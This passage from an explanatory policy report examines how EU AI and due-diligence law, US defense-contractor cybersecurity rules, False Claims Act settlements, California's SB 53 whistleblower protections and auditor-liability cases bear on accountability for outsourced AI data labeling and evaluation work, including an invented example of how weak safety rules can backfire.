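The AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. Suppose a company used the 50,000 medical ratings to build a system that helps hospitals decide which emergency patient to treat first. The Act classifies such a system as high-risk, so Article 17 would require the company to have a written quality management system, with procedures for labeling data and for testing the AI system during and after development. The company would remain responsible for these procedures even if a vendor did the labeling.

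Article 25 requires the provider and any company that supplies tools, services or components for the system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its own obligations. This gives the provider a legal reason to ask for the raters' logs. But the article doesn't require an inspection, and it doesn't require the supplier to pass the terms on to subcontractors. It also exempts free open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so it would not cover a library like the one that attackers used to reach Mercor.

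Neither article applies yet, because the EU postponed that part of the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the articles will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into products covered by certain EU safety laws from August 2, 2028. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the changes.

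Those standards matter because a provider that follows a European standard endorsed under the Act is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not create that presumption. The Act relies less on certificates than one might expect, mostly because providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, with no outside auditor.

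Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fall mainly under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They keep these duties when they hire a testing firm, but the Act does not specify what they must require of that firm, such as checking the internet connection before each run.

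### The due diligence directive

The EU's other relevant law, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760*, requires large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and among their business partners, and then to prevent or end it. It could help raters who work through the night, but it has little to do with whether a test machine is sealed. EU lawmakers narrowed the 2024 directive in February 2026 through *Directive (EU) 2026/470* and postponed its start to July 26, 2029.

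The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, however many employees they have. Google and Meta easily exceed that threshold.

The directive still covers indirect business partners, although the European Commission had proposed limiting it to direct ones, as Noerr's *CSDDD Amending Directive published in the Official Journal of the European Union* explains. It covers partners' work on developing a product or service, which should include data labeling. In the invented medical chain, the data vendor would be the developer's direct partner, and the outsourcing company in Manila and the recruitment platform would be indirect ones.

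The developer starts with what the directive calls scoping, which means identifying the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. Scoping replaced a duty to map impacts (Clifford Chance, *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms*, 2026). At this stage, the developer may use only information that is already reasonably available, so it generally can't send suppliers questions. It then examines the worst areas in depth. If several areas look equally bad, it may start with those that involve direct partners. It may ask a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it can't reasonably get the information elsewhere.

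This gives a buyer some reason not to learn too much. A developer that has never heard of the platform in Manila may not identify the risk there, and according to the directive's preamble, a company that took appropriate measures can miss a harm without penalty. A supervisor could reply that more information is reasonably available than buyers admit, since Caro and colleagues predicted most hidden subcontracting from a middleman's ordinary records.

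The directive requires a buyer that obtains a contractual promise from a supplier to verify that the supplier keeps it, and allows the buyer to use an independent third party to do so. But under the amended Article 29, companies that used such verification "may nevertheless be held liable in accordance with national law". The verifier must also be free of any conflict of interest. Read strictly, this requirement could exclude many social auditors, who depend on the company they inspect, or on its customer, for repeat business.

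The amendments also weakened enforcement. They removed the EU-wide rules on when victims can sue, leaving that question to each country, and capped fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A company has to reassess its measures only every five years unless something significant changes or it has reason to think they no longer work. Five years is a long time for a data vendor that may hire and lose thousands of freelancers in a few months. The amendments kept one useful duty: a company must, where relevant, change its own purchasing practices if they contribute to the harm.

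### Cybersecurity at American defense contractors

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has spent years on a question that AI developers also face, whether suppliers meet the requirements set for them. It shares sensitive technical information with hundreds of thousands of companies. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold this information have had to meet 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the most part, contractors assessed their own compliance.

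The Defense Department's security requirements for contractors did not work well. In 2018 the Washington Post reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including plans for an antiship missile. The department's inspector general audited several contractors the next year and found that they did not consistently apply the required controls. Some had weak passwords or did not ask for a second proof of identity at login.

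The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. At Level 1, a contractor with basic contract information assesses itself every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers more sensitive information and requires an assessment against all 110 requirements every three years. At Level 3, government assessors check a further 24 requirements, according to SecurityWeek. A senior official must also affirm every year that the contractor still complies.

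The Defense Department's cybersecurity requirements flow down to subcontractors that receive sensitive information. Feder, Grilli and colleagues, in *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*, put the number of contractors and subcontractors covered at 338,000, of which 230,000 are small businesses. Before a contractor shares sensitive information with a subcontractor, it has to make sure that the subcontractor has the required certification level. The government keeps the subcontractor's result in a database, but the contractor can't look it up there, so it has to ask the subcontractor and sees only what the subcontractor chooses to show.

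Self-assessments began on November 10, 2025. Many Level 2 contractors were supposed to need an outside assessor starting a year later, but the Department of War suspended that step on July 13, 2026. The 110 requirements still apply, but the suspension keeps the program in its first phase, with self-assessments and some government assessments.

The Pentagon suspended phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements because of cost. Government research suggested that the new phase would drive many businesses out of defense work (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026). There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts think the program needs thousands of assessors but has around 100. Even if only 50,000 companies needed an outside assessment every three years,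 each of 100 assessors would have to complete more than three a week.

SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department asked for comments and received more than 1,100, over half of which supported the pause. Their support is weak evidence that outside assessments were a bad idea, because many respondents would have had to pay for them. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had a better objection: the program relies too much on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes. Mandatory outside assessment never started, so its effect on contractors' security is unknown.

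### False statements about security

A self-assessment for the government, unlike a vendor's questionnaire, can expose a contractor to liability under the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes false statements to get paid may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An insider who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. The Justice Department has used the law in several cybersecurity cases.

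| Contractor | Settlement | Main allegation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance with security requirements |
| Penn State University, 2024 | $1.25 million | It lacked required controls and did not carry out its plans to add them |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | It left a false self-assessment score uncorrected |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | It did contract work on a system that lacked required controls |
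| Georgia Tech's research corporation, 2025 | $875,000 | It reported a score that did not describe the systems it used |

MORSECORP's case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. Scores run from –203 to 110, and in January 2021 the company reported 104. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the real score was –142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The government also alleged that MORSECORP had used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met the required security standard, so the case involved a requirement that never reached a supplier.

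None of the five settlements is a finding of liability, and five cases among hundreds of thousands of companies are weak evidence of how many others report false scores. But insiders started all five. Several had worked in security and could compare what they saw at work with what their employer told the government, which an auditor on a short visit can rarely do.

An AI developer has no equivalent power over a data vendor that lies on a questionnaire. The developer can end the contract or sue for its losses, but a rater who exposes the lie gets no share of any money recovered and may lose the work.

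### Who can safely report a danger

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, protects some people who report dangers at AI developers. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds two levels of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Only "covered employees", whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

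Whistleblower protections at both levels generally leave out contractors and their staff. LawAI thinks someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that they count as an employee, but evaluation vendors get no protection. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the same gap. If Irregular had fired an engineer for reporting the open internet connection to California's attorney general, SB 53 would not have protected the engineer.

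The law also does little about suppliers' confidentiality agreements. *California § 1107.1* forbids a developer from making a contract that stops a covered employee from disclosing a danger, but the ban does not cover a vendor's agreement with its raters.

Even a developer's own safety staff might have hesitated to report the open connection. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An unsealed test network might lead to harm on that scale, but the 2026 break-ins caused far less. A developer that retaliates against an employee for reporting faces a state fine of up to $10,000, and the employee can also sue for damages.

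Whistleblower protection can extend beyond employees. The False Claims Act protects employees, contractors and agents from retaliation. The EU's whistleblower directive covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report violations of the Act. It is doubtful how much these protections would help a rater in Manila, whose employer is subject to Philippine law.

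### Attempts to hold auditors liable

Workers and their families have tried, with little success, to hold auditors and buyers responsible after the Ali Enterprises fire and the Rana Plaza collapse. No court is known to have ordered a social auditor to pay for either disaster.

The auditors had contracts with factories or brands, not with the workers. Victims and their supporters therefore filed complaints under the guidelines for multinational companies set by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each government runs an office that can mediate complaints but can't order anyone to pay. A complaint in Italy about RINA, which had certified Ali Enterprises, led to mediation and a proposed agreement, but RINA declined to sign it. A complaint in Germany about TÜV Rheinland, which had audited a factory in Rana Plaza, ended in 2018 without an agreement.

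A lawsuit against a buyer also failed. Four Pakistanis sued KiK, a German retailer that was Ali Enterprises' main customer. In 2019 a court in Dortmund dismissed the case because they had sued too late under Pakistani law, and it never decided whether KiK was responsible. Public pressure had already led KiK to agree in 2016 to pay $5.15 million in compensation, after negotiations arranged by the International Labour Organization.

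In Canada, Rana Plaza victims sued the retailer Loblaw and Bureau Veritas, which had audited a factory in the building for Loblaw. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of the case in 2018. The court applied Bangladeshi law, under which most of the claims were filed too late, and agreed that neither company had owed the workers a duty of care. Bureau Veritas had agreed to a limited social audit, which did not cover the building's structure.

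This reasoning is hard to fault as contract law, but unfortunately it lets an auditor reduce its legal risk by promising to look at less. If courts made auditors liable for everything an audit missed, auditors might respond by narrowing their audits, raising fees or refusing to visit the most dangerous suppliers. They would have less room to narrow their audits if the law set a minimum scope.

Auditors have faced more legal risk where the law gives them an official role. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's top court held in 2017 that such a certifier has no general duty to inspect the devices or make surprise visits, but must act on evidence that something is wrong. In 2021 an appeals court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent, although the certifier said PIP had deceived it too. The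 AI Act will give certifiers a similar official role for some high-risk systems. A private auditor that a developer sends to a data vendor has no such role, and its position is closer to Bureau Veritas's.

### Rules that apply to only one company in the chain

A law can change how much care companies take even if they all obey it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example to summarize doctors' notes. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The companies first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist decides how much to add.

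Three researchers found that a weak rule on the specialist alone can make the product less safe than no rule at all. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, one of them explains that a rule is "weak" if it sets a minimum at or below what the companies would have reached anyway. Such a rule can reduce safety because the developer knows the specialist will have to make up any shortfall.

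An example with invented numbers, which leaves out performance and bargaining, shows how. Each point of safety in the final product earns each company $1 million. Providing g points costs the developer g²/8 million dollars, and adding d points costs the specialist d²/12 million dollars. With no rule, each company adds safety until another point would cost it more than $1 million, so the developer provides 4 points and the specialist adds 6.

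| Rule | Developer's points | Specialist's points | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 6 | 10 | $8.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Specialist's product must reach 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | $9.0 million | $2.3 million |
| Specialist's product must reach 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 | $11.0 million | $0.9 million |
| Developer must provide 5, and the product must reach 12 | 5 | 7 | 12 | $8.9 million | $7.9 million |

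Under the second rule, the developer can provide nothing and still count on a product with 9 points. It loses $1 million in revenue and saves $2 million in costs. The specialist works harder than before, but the product is less safe. A stricter rule on the specialist raises safety but leaves that company with almost no profit. With suitable rules on both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than with no rule, because each can invest knowing that the other must too. Laufer and colleagues also found this in some settings.

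The result assumes that one company's safety work can replace the other's, which is only partly true. A specialist can add filters to a careless developer's model but may not be able to find a flaw that training introduced. The example also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that nobody fakes it. The co-author says that the original model does not measure any existing law.

In outsourced work, the supplier is first in the chain and the developer is last. If a law held only the developer to a standard, a data vendor might label less carefully and leave the developer to find the mistakes. A contract can prevent this if it sets the vendor's share of the work and the developer can verify that work. Containment is different because nobody downstream can make up for a test machine with an open connection. The model therefore gives less reason to worry that the supplier will be careless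 about containment, and more reason to put a direct duty on whoever runs the machine.

### Whether legal duties make audits better

Audits probably need law behind them. The Gujarat reform depended on a regulator that could threaten to close a plant, and Toffel, Short and Ouellet found that private codes worked best in countries with binding labor commitments. A legal duty also protects careful buyers from competitors that save money by not checking, and it can make lying expensive, as it did for MORSECORP.

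The argument against legal requirements is that a law has to state what counts as compliance, and documents are the easiest thing for a regulator to count. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described in *Working Law* (2016) how this happened with discrimination law in American workplaces. Employers adopted policies and complaints procedures to show that they obeyed vague laws, and judges gradually came to treat these as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether they worked. A court deciding whether a developer took "appropriate measures" with a data vendor might likewise accept a code of conduct and an ISO certificate.

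Requiring audits by law can also lower their quality. If a law suddenly requires tens of thousands of assessments and only a hundred assessors exist, some companies will look for whoever is quickest and cheapest. The Delve allegations, if true, show that such a market can arise even without a legal requirement. Rules that small suppliers can't afford to follow may also leave buyers with fewer vendors, and so less leverage over those that remain.

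How a law is written probably matters more than whether there is one. The False Claims Act punishes contractors for false statements, not for lacking a certificate, and pays insiders who expose them, so written policies are a poor defense. The due diligence directive is more mixed. It does not treat third-party verification as a shield, but it lets a buyer begin with what it already knows. A rule for evaluation vendors modeled on the False Claims Act would require them to state before each run that they had tested the connection, and would penalize them if the logs proved otherwise. No such rule exists, and nobody has measured whether the settlements made other defense contractors more honest.
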